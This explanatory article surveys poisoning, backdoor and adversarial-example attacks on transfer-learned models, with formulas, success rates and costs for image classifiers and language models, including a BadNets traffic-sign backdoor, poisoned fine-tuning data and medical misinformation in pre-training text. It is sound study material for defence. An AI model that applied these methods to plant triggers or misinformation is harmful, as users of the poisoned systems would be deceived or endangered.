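# Security threats to transfer learning: data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples compared

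## How transfer learning works and where an attacker can reach it

Transfer learning adapts a machine-learning model that already performs one task to another task, instead of training a new model from scratch. Wu and He (2025), in *Trustworthy Transfer Learning*, describe it as a transfer of knowledge from a source domain to a target domain, which helps most when the target domain has few or no labelled examples. A hospital with a few hundred scans can start from a model that a large laboratory trained on millions of photographs. But the hospital then depends on a model whose training photographs it has usually never seen, and nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training.

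An attacker can exploit that dependence by corrupting the training data (data poisoning), by hiding a behaviour in the model that a chosen signal triggers (a backdoor), or by altering the model's inputs but not the model itself (adversarial examples). Researchers have studied these attacks most closely in image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, but the same attacks now affect language models too.

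### Copying, replacing and freezing layers

Few organisations have the data and hardware to train a large model. *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018), a study of how adapted models inherit weaknesses, gives the example of InceptionV3, an image classifier that Google released for general use. The model has 48 layers, and training it took about 1.28 million labelled images and two weeks on eight graphics processors. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied downloads from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models, and found that the average model downloaded in 2025 had 17 times as many weights as in 2020.

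A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which turns the output of the layer below into a new list of numbers. In an image model, the early layers respond to lines and edges, and later layers respond to larger and more specific patterns. The numbers that an inner layer produces for a picture are called the picture's features. To adapt a pre-trained model with N layers, the builder copies the first N − 1. The last layer has one output for each class of the old task, so the builder replaces it with a new layer that has one output for each class of the new task. The builder then freezes the first K layers, which keeps their weights unchanged, and trains the rest on the new data.

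The adapted model is $f(x) = h(g(x))$, where $g$ turns a picture $x$ into features and $h$ turns the features into a decision. If the builder trains only the last layer, $h$ is little more than a matrix multiplication, $Wg(x) + b$, and training sets only $W$ and $b$. Because the last layer receives only the features, two pictures with identical features get the same label whatever data the builder used. Wang and colleagues built their attack on this fact.

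How many layers to freeze is the builder's main choice. A deep-layer feature extractor freezes everything except the new last layer, so K = N − 1. A mid-layer feature extractor freezes fewer layers and lets the later ones adjust to the new task. In full fine-tuning K is zero: the copied weights serve as a starting point and all of them can move. Wang and colleagues tried each form on four tasks, with these accuracies:

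| New task | What the pre-trained model had learned | Deep-layer feature extractor | Mid-layer feature extractor (best K) | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces of 65 people | Faces of 2,622 other people | 98.55% | 98.00% (14 of 16 layers) | 75.85% |
| Irises of 1,000 people | Everyday objects | 88.27% | 88.22% (14 of 16) | 81.72% |
| 43 traffic signs | Everyday objects | 62.51% | 96.16% (10 of 16) | 94.39% |
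| 102 kinds of flower | Everyday objects | 43.63% | 92.45% (10 of 50) | 95.59% |

Similarity between the old task and the new one explains much of this. Features that separate 2,622 faces also separate 65 others. Features learned from everyday objects do badly on flowers unless the builder lets them change during training. The amount of data also matters, but it doesn't determine the choice alone. Full fine-tuning worked best on the flower task, even with only about 60 training images per class.

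For faces, small datasets strongly favour freezing layers. With just ten photographs of each of the 65 people, a model adapted from VGG-Face, a public face recogniser, reached 93.47% accuracy. A network of the same design that started from random weights scored close to the 1.5% expected from guessing. In another test, with 50 photographs per person, freezing all but the last layer gave 97.69%. When Wang and colleagues unfroze two more layers, accuracy fell to 19.1%, probably because there were too few examples to train so many weights. In a 16-layer network of this design, those two layers hold roughly 120 million weights, compared with about 270,000 in the new last layer, and the dataset had only 3,250 photographs.

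Freezing also takes less computing time, and in 2018 many deep-learning frameworks made the deep-layer feature extractor their default. Not everyone still works this way. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning of the whole model as the more realistic case. The difference matters for security because some attacks depend on layers that the builder never retrains.

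### The same process in language models

Language models are trained in a similar way, with more stages after pre-training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical sequence. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a vast quantity of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this next-token training on a much smaller set of good answers. People then compare alternative answers, and the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answer they prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some developers skip the reward model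 and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Learning from such comparisons, with or without a reward model, is called preference training.

Builders with little hardware often leave the original weights frozen and train a small add-on instead. The best-known kind is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ in the model, the builder trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + BA$ in its place. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have a width of 8, the add-on has about 65,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in $W$. People share these add-ons as separate files, so a user may combine a base model from one stranger with an adapter from another. The adapter changes what each layer produces, so freezing the original weights does not fix the features as freezing layers does in an image classifier.

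### Four places where an attacker can reach the model

A hypothetical company wants its staff entrance to open when a camera recognises an employee. It has 65 employees and 50 photographs of each. It downloads a public face model, replaces the last layer with one that has 65 outputs, freezes the other layers and trains the new one on the staff photographs. The door opens when the score for any one employee passes a threshold. This setup is close to the face experiment of Wang and colleagues and, judging by their results, it should work well.

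The upstream data, the photographs used to train the public model, are furthest from the company. Someone else collected them, quite possibly from the open web. An attacker who gets pictures into that collection can influence every model trained on it, and may do so without knowing the company exists. Vassilev and colleagues explain that publishers often distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and change what they serve. Users are also increasingly unable to check the training data themselves. According to Longpre and colleagues, models that disclosed their training data made up 79.3% of downloads in 2022 and 39% in 2025.

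An attacker can also target the released weights, either by publishing a malicious model or by altering someone else's and passing it on. Models are often shared and retrained. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found one IBM language model with 146 descendants over five generations. Only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring themselves, so the other 128 descendants all came from those two. A flaw in either could have spread to many models, though it might not have survived so much retraining. About a third of the models on the platform had no model card, the document that normally describes a model and how its makers built it.

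The downstream data are the staff photographs, which seem safer than they are because the company collects them itself. An employee may send in his own portrait, a contractor may crop and sort the files, and someone in the personnel office attaches the names. The employee controls his picture but not its label. Vassilev and colleagues call this a label limit, and an attacker who works under it needs clean-label poison, meaning examples whose labels look correct to anyone who checks. The contractor faces no such limit because he can move a file from one person's folder to another's.

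The last place an attacker can reach is the camera at the door, since anyone can stand in front of it. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. They also describe a face-recognition attack that used a computed pattern printed on spectacle frames, but that attack came from researchers. We therefore know that many people try to cheat face recognition, but much less about how many would take the trouble to compute an adversarial example.

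Different people usually control the points an attacker can reach. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026), a study of how attackers can cooperate, distinguishes data providers, model providers and the clients who send inputs to the finished system. Unlike a data provider, a model provider can change the model's design, including its architecture. These attackers could plausibly cooperate. For example, one person could tamper with the model and sell knowledge of the change to a client, who would then exploit it.

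An attacker can also reach places other than these four. *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) includes attacks that flip individual bits of a deployed model's weights, and Vassilev and colleagues add tampering with the training code. Both would threaten the company just as much if it had trained its model from scratch.

### Three attacks and their definitions

Data poisoning alters the training data, a backdoor attack alters how the model behaves when a trigger is present, and an adversarial example is an altered input that leaves the model unchanged. The first two can overlap, because an attacker can poison the training data to plant a backdoor.

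Sunglasses make a convenient illustration, since researchers have in fact used them, and earrings, as triggers against face recognisers. Suppose the contractor slips photographs of various people in one distinctive pair of sunglasses into the finance director's folder. The company trains its new layer, and from then on the door opens as if for the finance director whenever somebody wears that pair. The contractor has poisoned data, and the company has a model with a backdoor. He could instead have chosen poison that makes the system mistake one particular outsider for an employee, with no trigger at all. And a model provider could have planted the sunglasses backdoor by editing weights, without touching anybody's dataset. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, lists poisoned training data, compromised pre-trained encoders and altered model files as ways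 in. (An encoder is the part of a model that produces features.)

The NIST taxonomy (AI 100-2), whose latest edition dates from March 2025, offers the closest thing to standard definitions. Vassilev and colleagues define a poisoning attack as interference with a model during training. This includes data poisoning, in which the adversary "controls part of the training data", and model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model's parameters. A backdoor poisoning attack makes the model behave as the adversary chooses on inputs with a particular "backdoor pattern" (NIST's term for a trigger), such as a square of white pixels. An adversarial example is "a modified testing sample" that causes a model to misclassify or misbehave at deployment.

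NIST's "poisoning" is thus wider than data poisoning, because it also includes a downloaded model with doctored weights. Usage varies elsewhere. Duddu and colleagues, for example, define poisoning in terms of malicious records in the training data and treat backdoors as a variant of it. That definition covers the contractor with the sunglasses but not the model provider who edits weights directly.

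The attacks also differ in timing. Wu and colleagues divide a model's life into five stages and place adversarial examples only at inference, when the model receives an input. Backdoors span more than one stage, because someone has to plant the behaviour before or during training and someone has to present the trigger later. Vassilev and colleagues call backdoors the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Read strictly, this describes backdoors planted through data, and their own taxonomy also includes attackers who insert a trigger by controlling the model. Either way, someone must show the trigger to the camera, whereas after poisoning without a trigger, the outsider only has to show his own face.

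### What the attacker knows, what he wants and how to measure success

White-box access means knowing a model's weights. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues define white-box access more narrowly, as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and place a range of grey-box cases between the two. These intermediate cases are common in transfer learning. Anyone can download the public face model and so has white-box access to it, while the company's adapted model is a black box. But an attacker who knows which public model the company used already has nearly all of the adapted model's weights, because the company froze them.

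A targeted attack tries to make the model give one particular wrong answer, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. A thief who wants the system to take him for the finance director needs a targeted attack. A dismissed employee who wants the system not to recognise him needs only an untargeted one. In discussions of poisoning, "targeted" instead means changing the model's answer on a few chosen inputs, whereas availability poisoning damages its performance overall.

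Attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker chose. For a backdoor, the usual version that Jin and colleagues report amounts to

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i + t) = c\}}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images, $t$ is the trigger, $c$ is the class the attacker wants, and the top line counts the images that the model puts in that class once they carry the trigger. The formula has a weakness. It also counts images that belonged to the wanted class all along, on which the trigger had nothing to do. Jin and colleagues therefore report a stricter flip rate as well. It leaves out images that truly belong to the wanted class, and it counts a success only if the model gave some other answer before the trigger went on.

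The gap between the two measures can be large. In one of their tests, the model had to decide whether a tissue image showed a tumour, and the attacker wanted the answer "no tumour". An older attack, run for comparison, had a success rate of 57.02% by the usual formula but a flip rate of 1.89%. With only two classes, a useless trigger can look moderately effective by the usual formula. The company's door system has 65 classes, so the same inflation would add only a percentage point or two if the test photographs were evenly spread across them.

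Success rates for adversarial examples are measured differently from those for backdoors. Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 random pairs of pictures, each with a source that the model classified correctly and a target, and computed a separate alteration for each pair. A backdoor normally has one trigger that must work on many pictures. A 90% success rate therefore measures something different for each attack, and comparing the two rates directly means little without knowing how each was obtained.

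Clean accuracy is a model's accuracy on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Adversarial examples leave it unchanged because they don't alter the model, whereas availability poisoning is meant to lower it. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants clean accuracy to be high so that the owner will accept the model after testing it and put it to use. Of the five attacks compared in the tumour test, the one with the highest flip rate (71.81%) also left the model with the highest clean accuracy (87.95%), although the margins of error overlapped.

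## Data poisoning without a trigger

Poisoning without a trigger changes how a model treats ordinary inputs, so the attacker does not need to act after training. These attacks differ mainly in how many inputs they affect.

Availability poisoning aims to affect as many inputs as possible. In a 2017 study by Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, cited in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an attacker who could modify 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even against strong defences. But the model's owner can easily notice damage on that scale by testing the model on a private set of trusted examples, as Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bullseye Polytope*.

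Targeted poisoning hardly changes overall accuracy, so measuring accuracy won't reveal it. The target may be a single input, such as a photograph of a particular face, or a whole topic or task. For example, a poisoned language model may give bad advice about one medicine or mention one country in the poems it writes. Most work on image classifiers concerns single inputs, and later attacks build on feature collision, a method that Shafahi and colleagues introduced.

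### How one poisoned picture can be enough

The attacker starts with two pictures. The target is the picture he wants the model to get wrong later, for example a photograph of an airplane. The base is an ordinary picture from the class he wants the model to choose instead, for example a frog. He leaves the target unchanged, alters the base slightly, and gets the altered picture into the training data, where anyone who checks the labels sees a frog labeled "frog".

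The altered picture is the poison. With $g$ again standing for the layers that turn a picture into features, and with $x_t$ for the target and $x_b$ for the base, the attacker looks for

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|g(x) - g(x_t)\|^2 + \beta \, \|x - x_b\|^2$$

The first term is the squared distance between the poison's features and the target's. The second is the squared distance between the poison's pixels and the base's. A higher $\beta$ makes the poison look more like the base, but its features match the target's less well.

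To solve this, the attacker starts with the base image and repeats two steps. He first changes the pixels slightly to bring the image's features closer to the target's, using the public model's weights to calculate the change. Then he moves the pixels part of the way back towards the base. After many rounds, the picture still looks like a frog to a person but has nearly the same features as the airplane. This works because some tiny changes in pixels cause large changes in features, a weakness that adversarial examples also exploit.

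If the victim freezes $g$ and trains only the last layer, the poison's features can't change, so they stay very close to the target's. Training can only move the boundary between the classes, which $W$ and $b$ define. It moves that boundary until the poison is on the frog side, because the poison is labeled "frog". The target isn't in the training data, so nothing keeps it on the airplane side, and it is so close to the poison that it tends to end up on the frog side too.

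Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish, using 900 pictures of each and one poisoned picture. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different test picture as the target, and the attack always succeeded. The models gave their wrong answers with a median confidence of 99.6%. Accuracy on other pictures fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, and never by more than 0.4. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

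A perfect success rate is unusual, and Shafahi and colleagues warn against expecting it elsewhere. InceptionV3 produces 2,048 features for each picture, so the last layer had more weights than there were training pictures (1,801 with the poison). Such a layer can fit every training picture exactly, including a poison whose features resemble those of another class. When the researchers added cats as a third class, the attack still worked on all 100 targets they tried.

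The company with the camera at its staff entrance is in a similar position, since its new last layer also has far more weights than there are staff photographs. An employee could submit a correctly labelled portrait of himself, altered so that the network computes similar features for it and for a photograph of a friend. The door might later open for the friend. However, the attack targets one exact photograph, and it may not work on the new one the camera takes.

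### Why training every layer calls for more poison

A single poisoned image fails if training can change all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues showed why using a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Before retraining, the features of the poisoned frog image and the target airplane image overlapped, as the attacker intended. Retraining separated them again, grouping the poisoned image with the frogs and leaving the target with the airplanes. The final decision boundary barely moved, whereas in the dog-and-fish experiment it had turned by 23 degrees on average.

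Training had fit the poison's label in another way. The attack relies on early layers that respond too strongly to small changes in pixels. Once those layers can change, training corrects this, and the network then represents the poison as a frog, which is also what people see in the image.

To make it harder for retraining to separate the poisons from the target, the attacker can blend a faint copy of the target into each poison, at 30% opacity in most of the tests. The attacker also needs many poisons made from different bases, so that the network can't find features that separate all of them from the target. With enough poisons, the target's features are pulled into the wrong class. Using 50 poisons, Shafahi and colleagues made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. When they targeted the 50 airplanes that the network was least sure about, the success rate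 was 70%, compared with 53% for airplanes chosen at random.

### Surrounding the target with several poisons

Another weakness of feature collision is that the attacker has to know $g$. Each network produces its own features, so a poison that matches the target in one network may be far from it in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed making several poisons that surround the target, none of which has to match it.

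A linear last layer assigns features $z$ to class $\ell$ when

$$w_\ell \cdot z + b_\ell > w_i \cdot z + b_i \quad \text{for every other class } i$$

If this is true of the features $z_1, \dots, z_k$ of all the poisons, it is also true of any weighted average $c_1 z_1 + \dots + c_k z_k$ with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, since averaging preserves the inequality. The set of all such averages is the convex polytope, the solid shape with the poisons at its corners. So if the target's features lie inside the shape, any last layer that classifies all the poisons as $\ell$ must also classify the target as $\ell$. Zhu and colleagues proved the converse: if the target lies outside, some linear classifier can classify all the poisons as $\ell$ but not the target.

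Without access to the victim's network, the attacker trains substitutes and looks for poisons whose features surround the target's in all of them at once. Zhu and colleagues put five poisoned ships among 500 CIFAR-10 pictures and tried to make the victim classify a particular frog as a ship. They tested 50 frogs and eight victim networks, two of which had designs not found among the substitutes. Feature collision never succeeded more than half the time against any victim, while surrounding the target succeeded about half the time or more against most of them. When the victim trained all its layers, the attack almost never succeeded if it used only the last layer's features. Surrounding the target in several layers at once succeeded more than 60% of the time against designs that were among the substitutes.

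Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that the convex polytope attack stops improving as soon as the target is inside the shape. The target therefore tends to sit near the edge, and a small difference between networks can put it outside. Their version, bullseye polytope, gives every poison the same weight and so draws the target towards the centre:

$$\min \; \Big\| g(x_t) - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} g\big(x_p^{(j)}\big) \Big\|^2$$

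The formula shows one network, but the attack sums the same distance over all the substitutes, scaled to each network's features. Equal weights also avoid the slow search for the best ones. With frozen layers, making five poisons took 47 minutes instead of 1,002. The version that did best when the victim trained every layer averages several randomised passes through each substitute. It beat convex polytope by 26.75 percentage points in that setting, and by about 7 points when the victim trained only the last layer. To check that centring was the reason, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine sets of unequal weights, and the more unequal ones generally did worse.

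### Did the tests make the attacks look stronger than they are?

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argued that published success rates depended heavily on convenient test conditions. They first recreated the original set-ups and got success rates of 92% for feature collision with 50 poisons and 88% for convex polytope with five. Then they changed one condition at a time. Adding random crops and mirror images to the training data, which is routine for image classifiers, reduced these rates to 51% and 19%. When the victim's network had a different design from the one used to make the poisons, both rates fell below 20%. When they showed the model a mirror image of the target, feature collision worked only 7% of the time.

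They also objected to what the experiments tested. Some supposedly clean-label poisons were visibly distorted, including an unrecognisable cat. The convex polytope tests used only frogs and ships, and success rates varied widely with other pairs of classes. None of the experiments was really transfer learning, because the images used for adaptation came from the same dataset as those used for pre-training. This criticism also applies to the dog-and-fish experiment, since its images came from ImageNet, on which InceptionV3 had been pre-trained.

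Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark with the same rules for every attack. In its CIFAR-10 transfer test, the victim takes a network pre-trained on a different collection, freezes it and trains a new last layer on 2,500 pictures, of which 25 are poisons. No pixel may change by more than 8 steps out of 255. In the white-box test the attacker has the victim's pre-trained network, and in the black-box test he has to use another one. The benchmark repeats all this with TinyImageNet, a larger collection with more classes, and also tests networks that start from random weights. These are the success rates for attacks without a trigger, in per cent:

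| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, white-box | CIFAR-10, transfer, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, white-box | TinyImageNet, transfer, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.33 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.33 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26 | not tested | not tested | 32 |

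Witches' Brew (Geiping et al., 2020) targets networks trained from scratch. It alters the poisons so that training on them changes the weights in much the same way as training on the target with the wrong label would.

The two older attacks do badly here, and every attack in the transfer tests is weak when the attacker's network differs from the victim's. But the white-box columns matter most for a builder who downloads a popular public model and freezes it, because the attacker can download the same model. Bullseye polytope had success rates of 85% and 100% in those columns, under rules meant to be fair to the victim. Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that many of the methods posed no practical threat but some recent ones were a cause for concern.

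Aghakhani and colleagues, whose paper appeared at about the same time, welcomed these results. They also pointed to the 44% success rate on TinyImageNet with training from scratch, 12 points higher than that of an attack designed for that setting. However, each attack was tried only 25 times, so the difference is 11 successes against 8.

The bullseye polytope paper includes experiments that address some of the other objections. Over all 90 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 40.83% of the time, not far below its 47.25% on frogs and ships. To make the attack work on more than one exact picture, the paper uses poisons made from several photographs of the same car, taken from different angles. With five photographs instead of one, and still only five poisons, success on angles the attack had never used rose by more than 16 percentage points to 49.56%. In these tests the victim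 adapted a CIFAR-10 network to a separate collection of car pictures, which is much closer to real transfer learning.

Success fell to between 20% and 25% when the attacker's substitute networks shared no training pictures with the victim's network, which supports the sceptics. Bullseye polytope was hardly better than its predecessor in that setting. The employee with the altered portrait therefore has a realistic chance if he knows which public model the company froze and has several photographs of his friend, but a poor chance if he has to guess the model.

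### Poisoning a task in a language model

An attacker can target a whole kind of output from a language model. *PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for poisoning in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers added ten poisoned pairs of instructions and answers from one task, such as writing a poem from a title, to 1,000 harmless pairs from 20 other tasks. The poisoned answers read naturally but mention a year, animal, place or person's name that the attacker has chosen. The prompt needs no special word, only a request for the target task. The attack succeeds when the model's answer contains the chosen content.

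Sun and colleagues tested 12 open models with between 2 billion and 32 billion weights. On the poem task, the attack's success rate was above 70% for 11 of the 12 models when each was given the poison variant that worked best on it, and the highest rate was 91.5%. The average over all models and variants was 38.8%. On two story-writing tasks the average was 22.0% and 12.3%, probably because those prompts have more requirements for the story's content and leave less room for anything else. Larger models were not clearly more or less vulnerable than smaller ones.

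The design of the poison mattered more. Mentioning the chosen word five times in each poisoned answer, instead of once, raised the average success rate from 26.0% to 57.7%. With one mention, the success rate fell from 33.7% for answers of 100 words to 11.4% for answers of 1,000. In another variant, the target was any year from a set range. The ten poisoned answers contained seven different years, but the models used 39 on average, so they had evidently learned to put in a year and hadn't just memorised examples.

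Only ten of about 1,000 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, but the harmless ones included no examples of the target task, so everything the models learned about writing poems during fine-tuning came from the attacker. A few hundred clean poems in the builder's own data might make the attack much harder, but the benchmark doesn't test that case. In the variants with a single fixed word, the word appears in capitals in the training data, where a careful reader could notice it.

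The attack changed little else. The models' scores on three standard tests moved by one percentage point on average. The chosen content appeared in an average of 0.47% of answers to other tasks, and in 6.6% in the worst single case.

A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), found more leakage. Mainly to test an auditing method, the researchers made 108 poisoned versions of one Llama model, using 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples for each. They counted an attack as successful if at least 60% of answers on the target task contained the attacker's content, and 53 of the 108 models met that standard. But 23 of the models also put the content into at least 60% of their answers on some other task. When the researchers rephrased the instructions, the median success rate fell from 59% to 47%. The attack therefore depends partly on familiar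 wording as well as on the task, and its effects sometimes spread to other tasks.

As with images, the attack's success depends heavily on how the victim adapts the model. Most of the PoisonForge results come from LoRA adapters. On the three models where Sun, Suri and colleagues compared the two methods, the attack succeeded 43.1% of the time with LoRA and only 4.7% with full fine-tuning. They suggest that full fine-tuning spreads the effect of the poison over too many weights. However, they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which changed the weights less at each step and could account for part of the gap. Full fine-tuning alone is not a dependable protection, since in *Localize-and-Detect*, 16 of 72 fully fine-tuned models with names as the chosen content reached the 60% standard, all of them at the higher of the learning rates tested.

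### Medical misinformation in pre-training data

All these attacks target the data used for adaptation. Alber and colleagues (2025) instead simulated an attack on upstream data in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. For less than $100, they had a commercial chatbot write 50,000 medical articles with false and harmful advice, and they mixed some of these into the training text.

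The researchers first trained seven models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on 31.4 billion tokens. One model had clean data, and for the other six the false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the text. The researchers then had the models complete phrases about medical conditions and treatments, and reviewed hundreds of the completions for harmful content. Further tests focused on vaccines, and the researchers also trained models with 4 billion weights on 104.7 billion tokens.

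Alber and colleagues found that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with misinformation made a model more likely to produce harmful medical content, but the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. In a training run of 104.7 billion tokens, 0.001% is about a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 false articles of average length. Generating them would have cost less than four dollars.

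A tiny percentage can still be a lot of text. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already criticised percentages as a measure of an attacker's effort, because attacks that poisoned the same 1% of the data had very different success rates on datasets of different sizes. The percentage also doesn't show how much of the training data is about the target. The Pile contains far less text about one vaccine than about medicine in general, so a million false tokens could be a large share of the training text about that vaccine.

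The researchers tested these models straight after pre-training by having them complete text. A hospital would more likely use a model that had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and the experiment does not show how much of the misinformation would survive those stages.

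## Backdoors planted through training data

Once a backdoor is in place, its trigger can work on many inputs, including ones the attacker had not seen when creating the poisoned data.

### How a model learns a trigger

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, used a simple method. They took some of the training images, added copies with a small pattern stamped on them, and gave the copies whatever label the attacker wanted. Then they trained the network as usual, which means looking for the model $f$ that minimises

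$$\sum_{i} L\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \sum_{j \in P} L\big(f(x_j + t), c\big)$$

Here $L$ measures how wrong an answer is. The first sum covers the ordinary images $x_i$ with their correct labels $y_i$. The second covers the attacker's copies of the images in the set $P$, each with the trigger $t$ and the false label $c$. Each image in $P$ therefore appears twice, once unaltered with its true label and once with the trigger and the false label. The two versions differ only in the trigger, so the network can fit both labels only if it learns to recognise the trigger and lets it override the rest of the picture.

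Gu and colleagues first tried this on handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. They tested all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. At most 0.09% of the test digits with the trigger escaped the false label, and the error on clean digits rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points. In two of the backdoored networks, they found first-layer filters that seemed to only detect the trigger. In some runs they also had to adjust training settings such as the batch size (the number of images the network sees between updates), which someone who only supplies data could not do.

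They then moved to photographs of American traffic signs, which a network had to classify as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each of the three backdoored networks misclassified more than 90% of stop signs bearing its sticker as speed limits. Their average accuracy on signs without stickers was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. The researchers also put a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed the sign. The backdoored network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

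This poison is much easier to spot than the altered frogs of the previous section, because anyone who checks the labels will notice a stop sign labeled as a speed limit. The contractor with the sunglasses at the staff-entrance company also depends on nobody checking. Gu and colleagues trained every layer, so the network could learn its own detector for the stamp. But if the company freezes everything except the last layer, the contractor has to rely on features that already respond to sunglasses. A face model probably has some, but a single pixel in the corner might change the features too little for the last layer to use.

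### From American signs to Swedish ones

To test whether a backdoor survives transfer learning, Gu and colleagues trained a network on American traffic signs to give a random wrong answer when a sign carried a yellow square sticker. Before transfer, its accuracy on signs with the sticker was 1.3%. They then adapted the network to sort Swedish signs into five classes, as a victim who had downloaded it might. They froze the convolutional layers, which produce the features, and retrained the three layers above them from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. This replaced the layers that had turned the sticker into a wrong answer.

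On clean Swedish signs, the resulting model had an accuracy of 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a baseline model adapted from a network without a backdoor. With the sticker, the backdoored model's accuracy fell by 13.3 points to 61.6%. The baseline model's accuracy fell by 2.5 points to 70.2%, perhaps because the sticker hides part of the sign. The backdoor itself therefore accounts for a loss of about 11 points.

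The backdoor partly survived retraining because some layers were frozen. In the last frozen layer, some neurons had fired only when the sticker was present, and they still did so on Swedish signs. But those neurons had not fired while the new layers were being trained, so their signal disrupted the predictions without steering them towards a particular class. The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger drop in accuracy of 25%. That figure matches a version in which the attacker also multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20, which requires control of the released weights as well as the data.

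### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

In the digit experiment, stamping 10% of the training images was enough. An attacker could never supply 10% of the text that goes into a large language model, so later researchers looked for much smaller amounts, still measured as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. After clean supervised fine-tuning and preference training, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect; the exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. A backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish survived even at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

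All these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of poisoned documents from the effect of their number. The difference matters because developers train larger models on more text. An attacker would have to poison more documents for each new generation of models if the attack requires a fixed share, but not if it requires a fixed number.

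Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of these eight combinations of model and dataset with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds each time, for a total of 72 training runs. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger and then gibberish.

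The attack's success was measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable, such as gibberish. A rise of more than 50 when the trigger appears means the output has visibly broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended with a rise of more than 200. With 100, the attack failed at every size.

A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on 260 billion, so

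$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

For the smallest model, trained on its standard 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the text, about 22 times as large a share. The larger share did not make the attack more effective. Anthropic, the AI company behind the Claude models, took part in the research, and its charts show that 250 documents affected the smallest model least, raising its perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the larger models. With 500 documents, the increases were similar across all four model sizes.

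Larger models also learn more from each example, which could have hidden any dilution of the poison by the extra clean text. The runs with half and double the usual text help rule this out, because they vary the amount of clean text fourfold while keeping the model the same size. The backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents each time, usually between 100 and 250, which also explains why 100 were too few.

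Clean text probably has so little effect on the backdoor because the trigger never occurs in it, so nothing in the 260 billion tokens contradicts the attacker's documents about the trigger. As with the false medical articles in the previous section, the attack's success probably depends on the attacker's share of the text on the subject, and an attacker who invents the trigger writes all the text that contains it.

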